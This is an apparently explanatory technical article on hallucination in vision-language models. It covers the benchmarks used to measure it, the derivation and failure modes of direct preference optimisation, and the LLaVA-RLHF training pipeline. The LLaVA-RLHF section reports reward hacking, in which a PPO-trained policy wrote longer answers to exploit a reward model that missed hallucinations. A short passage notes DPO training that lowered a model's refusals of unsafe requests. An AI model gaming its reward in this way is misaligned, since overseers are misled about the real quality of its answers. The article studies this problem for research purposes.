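# Direct preference optimisation for reducing hallucination in vision-language models

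## How vision-language models hallucinate and how it is measured

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. Given a photograph, it can write a caption, answer a question or read a street sign, but it can also describe things that are not in the photograph. Researchers call a statement a hallucination if the image does not support it. An answer's faithfulness is the degree to which the image supports its statements. Hallucinations do the most harm when the user cannot check them, as when a blind person relies on a caption.

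Direct preference optimisation (DPO), one remedy for hallucination, trains the model on pairs of answers, one marked as better and one as worse. Unlike earlier methods, it does not need a reward model, which is a separate network that scores answers. How well it appears to work depends a good deal on how researchers count hallucinations, and their methods do not always give consistent results.

### Structure and training

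Li, Du and colleagues (2023) describe the usual design of a vision-language model in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*. An image encoder turns the picture into a list of vectors, a connecting module converts those vectors into the same form as the language model's word inputs, and the language model produces the text.

Much of the research on hallucination builds on LLaVA, an open model with a very simple design. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) uses a version with CLIP as the encoder, Vicuna (7 or 13 billion parameters) as the language model, and a single linear layer (one matrix multiplication) connecting them. The encoder cuts the image into squares 14 pixels wide, so a picture of 336 by 336 pixels becomes 24 × 24 = 576 vectors. The language model receives these along with the words of the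 user's question.

The model then writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the image, the question and the answer so far. Because the image is only one of these inputs, the model can write "fork" when the preceding words make it very likely, even if there is no fork in the picture.

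Developers first train the encoder and the language model separately. They then align the two on captioned images until the language model can produce a sensible caption for a picture. Finally, in supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers to questions about images. This stage uses much less data than its text-only equivalent. Sun and colleagues point out that LLaVA learned from about 150,000 synthetic conversations about images, while Flan, a collection for text-only models, has over 100 million examples.

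### Types and causes

If a photograph shows one brown dog lying on a rug to the left of an empty chair, an answer that mentions a cat contains an object hallucination. Describing the dog as white is an attribute error, describing two dogs is a number error, and placing the dog to the right of the chair is a position error. Saying that the dog is resting its head on the chair is a relation error, because it describes contact between the two that isn't there.

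Papers draw these boundaries differently, which matters when comparing their figures. *AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) counts number and action as attributes and limits relations to direct contact. *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) gives the most useful breakdown, based on human corrections to a model called Muffin's answers to about 1,400 prompts. Of these corrections, 41.2% concerned objects, 20.3% positions, 16.5% numbers, 10.0% attributes and 5.3% actions, and the rest were miscellaneous. A measure that checks only objects would have missed more than half of the errors these annotators found.

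The best-documented cause is that models rely on which words usually follow one another, rather than on the image. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, studied this in captioning systems older than today's models. They trained an image model to predict objects from the image alone and a language model to predict the next word from the preceding words alone, then checked which model's predictions the captioning errors resembled. One system described a plate of food "with broccoli and a fork", although there was no fork. The image model had predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, while the language model's top prediction for the last word was "fork". Systems that hallucinated more tended to make errors that resembled the language model's predictions.

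Li and colleagues found the same tendency in vision-language models. They used MSCOCO (COCO), a public collection of photographs in which annotators marked 80 kinds of everyday object. In four models, the ten most common kinds accounted for between 42% and 55% of the hallucinated objects in an average image. Among images with a dining table, the ten objects that most often accompany dining tables accounted for 56% to 66%. Because these figures are shares of all errors rather than error rates per mention, part of the effect may reflect how often the models name people and chairs.

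Yu and colleagues tested more directly whether models hallucinate objects that are typical of a scene. They had noticed that many models report a person in any picture of a street. They chose four scenes (living room, kitchen, bathroom, street), listed the ten most common objects in each, and compared how often a model hallucinated those objects in images of that scene and across all test images. For LLaVA-1.5, the rate for street objects rose from 20.6% across all images to 28.0% in streets, and the rate for living-room objects rose from 25.2% to 41.8% in living rooms. OpenAI's GPT-4V, the strongest model they tested, went from 8.2% to 19.4% in living rooms but barely changed in streets. There were exceptions, such as Qwen-VL, whose rate fell in bathrooms, but the average over the four scenes rose for every model.

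Another cause is training text that does not match its image, which is common in captions from the web. Example answers for fine-tuning can have the same problem. A text-only version of GPT-4 wrote LLaVA's from captions and object coordinates, without access to the pictures, so the model was trained to imitate any plausible detail that GPT-4 added. Random cropping, which developers often use to add variety to training images, can also create a mismatch by removing an object that the caption mentions. When Yu and colleagues put cropping back into their training recipe, the share of answers with a hallucination rose from 55.5% to 59.6%. This is weak evidence that cropping increases hallucination, because the difference is only six answers on a test of 146 items, and object errors taken alone went down.

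Fine-tuning can also teach a model to guess even when every example answer is correct. Sun and colleagues argue that this happens because the people who write the answers do not know which details the model can detect in the image. If an answer names the city on a distant sign, but the encoder renders the sign too coarsely to read, the model can reduce its training error only by learning to name a likely city. In one of their examples, the picture shows a parked motorcycle with no rider, and the question asks for the rider's gender. The original LLaVA answered that the rider was a woman, and a version with better fine-tuning data said a man. Supervised fine-tuning contains no examples of wrong answers marked as wrong, and both Sun's group and Yu's take that as the reason to train on human preferences.

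Besides language habits and bad text, Wang and colleagues list information loss in the vision encoder as a cause of hallucination. If a detail never reaches the language model, careful wording of the answer cannot restore it.

### Counting objects: CHAIR, Object HalBench and AMBER

CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance, comes from the 2018 paper by Rohrbach and colleagues. A program splits a caption into words, puts plurals into the singular and looks each word up in a list of synonyms for the 80 COCO objects, so that "player" counts as a person. A special rule keeps "hot dog" from counting as a dog. The program then compares the result with the objects really in the image. For these it draws on both COCO's labels and the captions that people wrote for the same image, since each source has gaps that would turn correct mentions into errors. Two figures come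 out:

CHAIRi = absent objects mentioned ÷ all objects mentioned

CHAIRs = captions that mention an absent object ÷ all captions

Neither reflects what a caption leaves out. Coverage, also called recall, measures this as the share of objects in the image that the caption mentions.

Suppose an image contains 10 objects and a caption names 8, of which 2 are absent from the image. CHAIRi, the share of named objects that are absent, is 2/8, or 25%. The caption correctly names 6 of the 10 objects, so coverage is 60%. CHAIRs counts this as one bad caption, as it would if only one object were absent. If the caption named only 3 plainly visible objects, CHAIRi would drop to zero and coverage to 30%. A model can thus improve its CHAIR score by writing less. In *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs*, Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues at Apple (2024) criticise the common practice of publishing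 CHAIR without recall.

The wording of the prompt also affects CHAIR scores considerably. When Li and colleagues changed the prompt from "generate a short caption of the image" to "provide a brief description of the given image", LLaVA's CHAIRi rose from 10.5% to 18.8% and mPLUG-Owl's from 14.8% to 30.2%. Both models gave longer answers to the second prompt, and mPLUG-Owl's were nearly three times as long. The change also reversed the ranking of LLaVA and another model. CHAIR scores from two papers are comparable only if the prompts and length limits match. Researchers still use the measure, and *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) applies it to detailed descriptions of up to 512 tokens.

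Object HalBench applies the same idea to long descriptions of 300 COCO images. Yu and colleagues use eight differently worded prompts to make the scores more stable, and a GPT model helps pick out the objects. They report a response-level rate, which corresponds to CHAIRs, and a mention-level rate, which corresponds to CHAIRi. In their 2023 results, LLaVA-1.5 had a response-level rate of 46.3% and a mention-level rate of 22.6%, compared with 13.6% and 7.3% for GPT-4V.

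The Apple team found both the original CHAIR procedure and Object HalBench "significantly noisy". In their examples, each detects some invented objects but misses others in the same answer. A model's score may therefore improve because it has stopped making the errors the program can detect, even though it still makes the rest.

AMBER, the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, avoids some of these problems. Its 1,004 images come from test sets and copyright-free collections, to reduce the chance that they were in a model's training data, and annotators listed all visible objects, including background such as carpet and floor. AMBER also has yes/no questions, but studies of preference training rely mostly on its generative part, in which the model receives the prompt "Describe this image." A program extracts the nouns from each answer, keeps those that occur somewhere in the benchmark's object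 lists, and computes CHAIR, coverage and a hallucination rate, which is the share of answers with at least one absent object. It also computes Cog, the share of mentions that refer to objects the annotators had marked in advance as likely hallucinations for that image. AMBER computes CHAIR for each answer and then averages, whereas the original CHAIRi divides totals taken over all answers, so the two scores can differ for the same answers.

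Wang and colleagues' scores from 2023, in per cent, show why it helps to have all the figures side by side:

| Model | CHAIR | Coverage | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 13.6 | 63.0 | 65.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 7.8 | 51.0 | 36.4 |
| Qwen-VL | 5.5 | 49.4 | 23.6 |
| GPT-4V | 4.6 | 67.1 | 30.7 |

GPT-4V has the lowest CHAIR score, but its answers contain at least one error more often than Qwen-VL's do, presumably because it mentions more objects and so has more chances to make a mistake. Which model is more faithful depends on whether one measures the share of mentioned objects that are wrong or the share of answers that contain any error.

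### Questions and judges: POPE, MMHal-Bench and MHumanEval

Li and colleagues designed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) because CHAIR's results depend on the prompt and caption length. POPE uses yes/no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" about 500 COCO images. Each image has three questions about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. The absent objects are either drawn at random, the most frequent in the whole collection, or those that most often occur with the objects in the image. Models do worst in the last case, called the adversarial setting, which exploits the language habits described above.

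The main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of present objects that get a "yes"). F1 can be misleading because a program that always answered "yes" would score 66.7%, with a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%. The original LLaVA scored 67.0% in the adversarial setting and answered "yes" to 99% of the questions.

Researchers disagree about whether yes/no answers predict what a model will write in a description. Li and colleagues found that captions from the model InstructBLIP mentioned none of the 1,303 objects for which it had answered "no". But InstructBLIP's captions in their prompt tests averaged about eight words, which left little room for invented objects. Sun's group and Yu's group both found that yes/no tests poorly predict what models write in long answers.

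POPE also inherits COCO's labelling errors. The Apple team's models levelled off between 86% and 88% on POPE while they kept improving elsewhere. The team checked 100 answers that POPE had scored as wrong and found that in as many as 20, the official label was wrong or open to dispute. Some disputes were over whether a vehicle was a car or a truck. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) then relabelled all 500 images. Among the questions with the official answer "yes", 9.3% had the wrong label and another 13.8% were ambiguous; annotators had mistaken a scooter for a motorcycle and parsley for broccoli. The "no" labels were much better, with 1.7% wrong and 4.3% ambiguous. The corrections changed the ranking of the 17 models tested, and InternVL2.5-26B fell from first to tenth.

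Wrong labels can affect good models' scores more than Apple's 20% suggests. *SpecLook* (2026) describes a system that answers some questions after a single view of the image. Under POPE's original labels, 234 of those answers counted as wrong. With the corrected labels, 137 of them were right and 41 were dropped as ambiguous, which leaves 56 real errors. The system answers after a single view only when it rates its answer as reliable, so one would expect bad labels to be overrepresented among these apparent errors. Still, a difference of a point or two between strong models on the original POPE means very little.

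MMHal-Bench, by Sun and colleagues, has 96 open questions of eight types (including attributes, counting and spatial relations) across 12 object topics. To make the set hard, its makers chose questions on which the original LLaVA hallucinated. GPT-4 grades each answer from 0 to 6. The version used takes only text, so it relies on the question, a list of the kinds of object in the image and one human-written reference answer. Sun and colleagues report that it agreed with human judges in 94% of cases, on answers from two 2023 models.

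The Apple team found GPT-4 less reliable as a judge. When they reviewed the wins and losses between two of their own models, they disagreed with its verdict in 21 of 96 cases. In one case, the question was how many people were in the picture, and the reference answer was four. The model answered that there were four, "a man, a woman, and two children", and GPT-4 marked this as a hallucination. GPT-4 had only a text description, which listed a girl among the things in the picture but did not say who the four people were, so it could not confirm the detail. It also missed a hallucination when a model invented a side view of a backpack. A judge of this kind penalises correct detail, so it tends to favour models that say little, and Sun and colleagues themselves warn that short or evasive answers can score well. The Apple team kept the questions but used a later model, GPT-4o, as the judge and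 gave it the image. Yu and colleagues also distrusted the text-only judge and had people determine the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench.

MHumanEval combines 50 items from Object HalBench with the 96 from MMHal-Bench. Annotators mark every hallucinated passage in an answer and its type. This is the most trustworthy of the measures in one respect, since a person looks at the picture and counts all kinds of error. It also gives much higher error rates. GPT-4V had an error in 13.6% of its answers on Object HalBench and 45.9% on MHumanEval. Part of the gap comes from the harder questions, and part from the positions, numbers and other details that a check of COCO objects leaves out.

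The weakness of MHumanEval is its size. With 146 items, a rate near 50% carries a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way, and for the 96 questions of MMHal-Bench the margin is about 10. Many of the improvements that papers report on these two tests are smaller than that. (Comparisons of two models on the same questions are somewhat tighter, but papers rarely publish the answer-by-answer results one would need to work that out.)

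### The strongest models in late 2026

All these benchmarks date from 2023 or before, and so do most of the scores above. Current models are far better, but their remaining errors are still mostly visual. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 prompts that people find easy. One task is to count the coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The best five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to succeed on every repeated try and every close variant of a prompt. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning before the answer helped far less with visual perception than with text.

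Counting errors seem especially persistent. On *HumanSightBench* (2026), a visual perception test of models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, accuracy on counting questions ranges from 4.6% to 27.5%. Before GPT-6 Astra was added, 16% of all items were answered incorrectly by all eight models in all three runs. Both tests favour difficult items, so neither measures the error rate in everyday use. A wrong count is still a hallucination, because the image does not support it, but CHAIR, Object HalBench and POPE would not detect any of these errors because they check only whether an object is present.

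## From reward models to direct preference optimisation

The older way to learn from preference pairs (a better and a worse answer to the same image and prompt) is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It first fits a reward model to the pairs and then trains the vision-language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. DPO skips the reward model, but its loss follows from the RLHF objective in a few lines of algebra.

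### The RLHF objective

Let m be the image, x the prompt and y an answer. The policy is the model being trained. It defines a probability distribution π_θ(y | m, x) over answers, where θ are its adjustable weights. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-probability is the sum of their log-probabilities. All logarithms are natural. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the policy from before preference training.

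The first stage of RLHF trains the reward model, whose score for an answer is r(m, x, y). Annotators supply comparisons because absolute scores are hard to collect. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links the two. If y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one, then

P(y⁺ beats y⁻ | m, x) = σ( r(m, x, y⁺) − r(m, x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

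The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until this formula assigns high probability to the annotators' choices. Only differences in score matter, so adding ten points to every answer about one image would not change the predictions.

The second stage trains the policy to

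maximise E[ r(m, x, y) ] − β · KL( π_θ(· | m, x) ‖ π_ref(· | m, x) )

Here E is the average over images and prompts from the training set and over answers sampled from the policy. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π_θ / π_ref) over answers sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they become more different. The positive constant β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. Without the penalty, the policy could drift towards odd answers that the reward model happens to score highly.

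Early RLHF systems mostly used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for this stage. PPO samples answers from the current policy, scores them, and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A value network predicts the expected score, so that each update can depend on whether an answer scored above or below the prediction.

### Deriving the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution. They worked only with text, but the steps are the same when an image is included. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) write out these steps in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*.

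For a single image and prompt, define

π_opt(y | m, x) = π_ref(y | m, x) · exp( r(m, x, y) / β ) / Z(m, x)

where Z(m, x) is the sum of π_ref(y | m, x) · exp( r(m, x, y) / β ) over all possible answers y. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. With these definitions, one can rewrite the RLHF objective as

β log Z(m, x) − β · KL( π_θ ‖ π_opt )

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when π_θ equals π_opt, so π_opt is the optimal policy. It reweights the reference model's probabilities in favour of answers with higher rewards. With β = 0.1, a reward difference of 0.2 multiplies the odds of the higher-reward answer against the other by e², or about 7.4.

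This formula is useless for direct computation, because nobody can evaluate Z. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than 10^450 possible answers of 100 tokens. But one can take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(m, x, y) = β log [ π_opt(y | m, x) / π_ref(y | m, x) ] + β log Z(m, x)

The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards. Both answers in a pair belong to the same image and prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z(m, x), and subtraction removes it. The last step replaces the unknown π_opt with the trainable policy π_θ and takes the negative logarithm of the probability of the annotator's choice:

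loss = −log σ( r̂(m, x, y⁺) − r̂(m, x, y⁻) )

r̂(m, x, y) = β log [ π_θ(y | m, x) / π_ref(y | m, x) ]

The quantity r̂ is the implicit reward. It is positive if training has made an answer more likely than under the reference model, and negative if less likely. The margin is the difference between the implicit rewards of the two answers in a pair. Training minimises the average loss over all pairs.

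The cancellation fails if the two sides of a comparison have different images, because Z(m, x) then takes two different values. *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) points this out about methods that compare one answer under an original and an altered image. Those methods ignore the difference between the logarithms of the two values, which is a constant. Ignoring it changes the size of each update but not its direction.

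The gradient, which determines how each training step changes the weights, is

∇loss = −β · σ(−margin) · [ ∇log π_θ(y⁺ | m, x) − ∇log π_θ(y⁻ | m, x) ]

Training moves against the gradient, so the bracketed term pushes the probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected answer down. The factor σ(−margin) weights each pair. It starts at 0.5, because the policy and the reference model are identical and every margin is zero. At a margin of 2 it is 0.12, and at −2 it is 0.88. Training therefore concentrates on pairs whose implicit rewards are in the wrong order and gives the others less weight as their margins grow.

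### What DPO removes and what remains

PPO-style RLHF needs four networks: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value network. DPO needs only the first two. It also does no sampling during training. The pairs of answers are fixed in advance, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that DPO can compute the exact gradient from them. The reference model's log-probabilities for the answers never change, so a developer can calculate them once and then unload that model. Training then looks much like supervised fine-tuning with two answers per example.

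DPO still needs judgements of which answer is better. For hallucination, a person, a stronger model or an automatic check makes them by comparing the answers with the picture, and any mistakes carry over into training. Usually a model must also have generated the candidate answers beforehand. The common label "reward-free" is also a little misleading, because training fits a reward function, r̂, inside the policy.

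*From r to Q* (2024), a follow-up by Rafailov's group, splits the implicit reward into contributions from single tokens. The researchers trained a text model on preferences between whole summaries of Reddit posts, with no labels on individual words. They then put two errors into a correct summary of a post about a job offer: a salary of 250k instead of 38k, and a "management position" instead of an entry-level one. The token rewards changed at the wrong words and stayed about the same elsewhere. This was a qualitative demonstration on text, but it gives some reason to think that labels on whole answers can teach a model which detail was wrong.

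### Why good answers can become less likely

DPO's loss depends on the difference between the changes in the two answers' log-probabilities, so it can fall even when both answers become less likely. Suppose β = 0.1 and training moves the preferred answer's log-probability from −40 to −45 and the rejected answer's from −42 to −67. The implicit rewards are then 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5 and 0.1 × (−25) = −2.5, so the margin is 2.0. The loss has fallen from log 2 = 0.693 to log(1 + e⁻²) = 0.127, even though the preferred answer has become e⁵, or about 148, times less likely.

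| | Before training | Both fall | Preferred answer rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, preferred | −40 | −45 | −35 |
| Log-probability, rejected | −42 | −67 | −57 |
| Margin | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.127 | 0.127 |

The last column shows the outcome most people would expect from the method's name, but the loss is the same in both cases. The weight on the pair has also dropped from 0.5 to 0.12 in both, so further training does little to raise the preferred answer's probability again.

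All probabilities sum to one, so other answers gain whatever these two lose. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls the fall likelihood displacement, and describes it as benign or catastrophic depending on which answers gain. A log-probability of −40 corresponds to about 4 in 10^18, so the model would practically never have produced that exact wording anyway. The fall does no harm if the gains go to other correct descriptions of the same picture, but if they go to descriptions with an invented cat, training has increased hallucination even though the loss went down.

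Some decline is expected. *From r to Q* derives this from the identity that the average implicit reward, over answers sampled from the reference model, equals −β · KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), which is negative whenever the policy differs from the reference model. Developers commonly fine-tune on the preferred answers first, as Rafailov and colleagues recommend. This makes those answers typical of what the reference model produces, so their average implicit reward has to fall. In the Reddit experiments, the implicit rewards of both preferred and rejected answers declined after such fine-tuning, but without it the preferred answers' rewards stayed above zero. The identity does not determine which answers gain probability, however.

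Razin and colleagues showed that the lost probability can go to words with the opposite meaning, even when a language model is trained with DPO on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained. When they trained it to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.96 to 0.27, but variants of "Yes" with different spacing or capitals gained instead. They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and the share it refused fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

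Their explanation starts from how a language model chooses words. The model scores each word in its vocabulary by the inner product of the word's vector with the model's internal state. A DPO step moves that state in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's vector. When "No" is preferred to "Never", the two vectors are similar and mostly cancel. The remaining direction may have little to do with "No" and may point towards "Yes".

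For longer answers, Razin and colleagues define the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. It sums the model's internal state vectors over each answer, takes the inner product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared length of the preferred answer's summed vector. Pairs with high scores contributed most to the displacement. *Smaug* (2024) reports a related pattern, in which preferred answers lose probability especially in datasets whose pairs differ by few edits. This is a problem for work on hallucination because the cleanest way to teach a model that the dog is brown is a pair of captions that differ only in the dog's colour, and such pairs are probably among the most prone to this loss. Word overlap is only a rough guide, however. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, CHES identified the harmful pairs, but measures based on word overlap did not.

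The shape of the loss adds to the problem. Measured in plain probabilities, the loss is more sensitive to the rejected answer than to the preferred one by a factor of π_θ(y⁺) / π_θ(y⁻). In the example above, this factor is about 7 at the start and over three billion at the end. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO* (2024) similarly concludes that DPO lowers the probability of rejected answers faster than it raises that of preferred ones. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) adds that when both probabilities fall, the lost probability moves to answers outside the training data.

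There is some evidence about which answers outside the pair gain probability. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a "squeezing effect", in which pushing down an already unlikely answer concentrates probability on whatever was already most likely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) finds the same effect in a small text model, Pythia-410M. In vision-language models, *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) traces squeezing to rejected answers that are too easy to reject. The loss on such a pair is small, but the weighting term does not shrink enough to suppress the push against the rejected answer. If the most likely continuation comes more from language habits than from the image, like the fork beside the broccoli, squeezing could reinforce the errors that training was meant to remove.

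*DPO-Shift* (2025) finds that the effect also occurs on held-out test data. One remedy is to add an ordinary fine-tuning loss on the preferred answer. Another, used by mDPO and by Liu and colleagues, is to add an anchor term that penalises a low implicit reward for that answer. Razin and colleagues had more success removing high-CHES pairs from the data than adding the fine-tuning loss.

### When DPO and RLHF share an optimum

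The derivation guarantees that RLHF and DPO end at the same policy only under strong assumptions. Preferences must follow the Bradley-Terry model. The reference model must give every answer some probability, and the comparisons must cover the answers it can produce. The policy network must be flexible enough to represent π_opt, and the reward model flexible enough to represent the true reward. There must also be unlimited data, and training must find the exact minimum of the loss. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, prove that the two methods perform equally well under these assumptions.

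The analysis also covers cases where data are unlimited but a network is too limited. If the policy cannot represent the optimum but the reward model is adequate, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes strictly better. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO does at least as well as RLHF and sometimes strictly better. When both are limited, either method can do better, so theory alone does not settle which to prefer for a given vision-language model.

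Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, use a small example to show how DPO can make a limited policy worse. Three answers, A, B and C, have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and each starts with a probability of one third. The policy has a single adjustable number, and raising it makes A more likely and B less likely. If nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, DPO raises the number because A usually wins, and this lowers the probability of B, the best answer. Raising the number from 0 to 0.5, for instance, reduces B's probability from 33% to 19% and the average reward from 2.0 to about 1.9. This can happen even when every label is correct and the data is unlimited. RLHF avoids the problem because it would first learn that B has the highest reward and then lower the number. DPO's result can therefore depend on which pairs are collected.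 The example is artificial, and real models have billions of weights, but they too cannot set the probability of every answer independently.

The difference is larger when data are finite. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which the reward depends on only k of d features. With n comparisons, DPO's estimation error is at least on the order of d/n, whereas a reward model's error can be as low as roughly k log d / n. If ten of 10,000 features matter, the difference is about a hundredfold, ignoring constants. This advantage depends on fitting the reward model with a method designed to find a small set of relevant features. Ordinary reward-model training does not use such a method, so the practical gap may be much smaller.

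Scarce labels also weaken the effect of β, which in the derivation sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. If annotators compare each pair only once, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, and no finite margin minimises it. The policy then stays close to the reference model largely because training stops early.

A poor reference model can also cause problems, though theorists disagree about what this implies. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show that DPO's loss can fall while the policy still favours the rejected answer. Suppose the preferred answer starts at a log-probability of −60 and the rejected one at −30, with β = 0.1 and a true reward difference of 2. The optimal policy narrows this gap of 30 by 2/0.1 = 20, which leaves the rejected answer e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times more likely. They conclude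 that DPO and RLHF are not equivalent in such cases. But their own formula implies that the RLHF optimum also favours the rejected answer here, and the derivation never required it to favour the preferred one. The example is better evidence that a large β can preserve the reference model's wrong preference under either method.

DPO's use of fixed pairs is a more basic difference. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) prove that every policy PPO can reach by exactly optimising a fitted reward model also minimises the DPO loss, but that some policies that minimise the DPO loss cannot be reached this way. In their counterexample, the reference model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each and a third answer zero, and the data contain one comparison, in which the first answer is preferred to the second. A policy that gives the first answer 0.1, the second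 zero and the third 0.9 minimises the DPO loss. PPO's objective rules this policy out, because the KL penalty for an answer that the reference model never gives is infinite. The reference model's zero probability violates one of DPO's assumptions, but Xu and colleagues saw a milder version of the problem when they trained small networks on eight prompts and eight answers, where DPO raised the probability of one answer missing from the data from 0.11 to 0.23.

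The reward model in that experiment also overrated some missing answers. PPO still kept their probability low because it samples from the current policy and applies the KL penalty to those samples. DPO constrains the model only on the answers in its pairs, which the model may hardly ever give, a problem that OPA-DPO addresses. If a vision-language model starts to invent a new kind of object halfway through training, no pair in a fixed dataset will mark it as wrong. PPO will sample the answer, although the reward model may still fail to detect that the object is not in the picture.

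## LLaVA-RLHF: training with a separate reward model

Sun and colleagues ran into this problem in 2023 when they built LLaVA-RLHF, the first vision-language model trained with RLHF. Their reward model missed hallucinations, and PPO pushed the policy towards answers that exploited this weakness. Much of their method aims to fix the reward model, which later direct methods tried to eliminate.

### Ten thousand comparisons

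Before any preference training, Sun and colleagues improved the fine-tuning data. They kept 98,000 of LLaVA's synthetic conversations and added about 122,000 examples based on human annotations: yes/no questions from VQA-v2, multiple-choice questions from A-OKVQA and captions from Flickr30k. They used this data to train LLaVA-SFT+ in two sizes, with 7 and 13 billion parameters (7B and 13B). LLaVA-RLHF starts from this model, so the effect of reinforcement learning has to be measured against LLaVA-SFT+, not the original LLaVA.

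To collect comparisons, the researchers took 10,000 conversations that they had held out of fine-tuning and sampled new versions of the last answer from their fine-tuned model. Crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then compared the answers two at a time. The comparisons cost $3,000 in total, or 30 cents each.

The form had two questions: which answer had fewer hallucinations, given the image, and which was more helpful or less incorrect. The second counted only if the worker chose a tie on the first. A dull, accurate answer should therefore beat a useful one with an invented detail. Workers also received worked examples, one of which contradicts itself as printed in the paper. It labels the first answer about a sleeping cat as having fewer hallucinations, but according to its explanation, that answer misplaces the cat's paws and the second is accurate. This may be only a misprint, but if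 the workers saw it in that form, it probably added noise to the labels.

The form separates accuracy from helpfulness, but Sun and colleagues trained a single reward model on the workers' final choices. These labels did not show whether an answer was chosen for its accuracy or its helpfulness, or which words in an answer were wrong. Sun and colleagues considered a separate reward model for honesty but left it to future work.

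### The reward model and PPO

The reward model is the 13B version of LLaVA-SFT+ with its next-token output replaced by a linear layer, which converts the network's internal state at the last token into a single score for the whole answer. Sun and colleagues used this 13B reward model even for the 7B policy. The reward model has a larger language model and receives images at 336 by 336 pixels, compared with 256 by 256 for the 7B policy, so it may detect what the policy misses.

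PPO's value network starts as a copy of the reward model, so it is just as large. For a 7B policy, the four networks have 7 + 7 + 13 + 13 = 40 billion parameters. At two bytes each, these would take up 80 GB, the entire memory of one of the eight A100 GPUs used to train LLaVA-RLHF. DPO with the same policy would need 14 billion parameters. To make PPO fit, the team used LoRA, which freezes a network's weights and trains only small matrices added to them.

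PPO training ran for about 500 steps on the other 50,000 held-out conversations and another 22,000 closed questions. The team kept only the first question of each conversation, because the later synthetic answers might already contain hallucinations.

### How the policy exploited the reward model

In early experiments, the reward model sometimes failed to detect hallucinations in the policy's answers. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the reward model having started as a copy of the fine-tuned model, which already had trouble understanding images. If a model describes a rider on a parked motorcycle when there is none, a reward model copied from it is poorly suited to catching that error.

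The policy learned to write longer answers because they earned higher scores. Longer answers contain more statements, and so more opportunities for error. Researchers call it reward hacking when the reward model's scores rise but people see no improvement in the answers.

Standard RLHF with the 13B reward model raised the 7B model's score on LLaVA-Bench from 86.3 to 93.4, but its score on MMHal-Bench, which concentrates on hallucination, stayed at 1.8 out of 6. LLaVA-Bench measures general helpfulness on 90 questions about images. GPT-4 rates the model's answers against those of a text-only GPT-4, and a score of 100 means the two are equally good.

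Later work suggests that a reward model can do well in testing while barely using the image. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on three public sets of preference pairs about images. When they removed the image at test time, accuracy fell by only 2.8 percentage points on average. In one dataset, the rejected answers were made by inserting hallucinations into correct answers, and the models learned to recognise the kind of irrelevant detail this tends to add. The study did not use Sun's data, but a reward model that relied on such cues would miss any hallucination that reads naturally. DPO could presumably learn the same shortcuts, since it trains on the same kind of pairs.

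### Captions, correct answers and a length penalty

The usual remedy for reward hacking is to collect new human comparisons of the policy's latest answers. Sun and colleagues considered this too expensive and doubted that more comparisons would make the reward model much better at checking images. Their alternative, Factually Augmented RLHF (Fact-RLHF), gives the reward model reference text about the image. For most questions, this text is five human-written COCO captions; for A-OKVQA questions, it is three rationales explaining why an answer is correct. The reward model receives the text both when it learns from the 10,000 comparisons and when it scores answers during PPO, but the policy never receives it.

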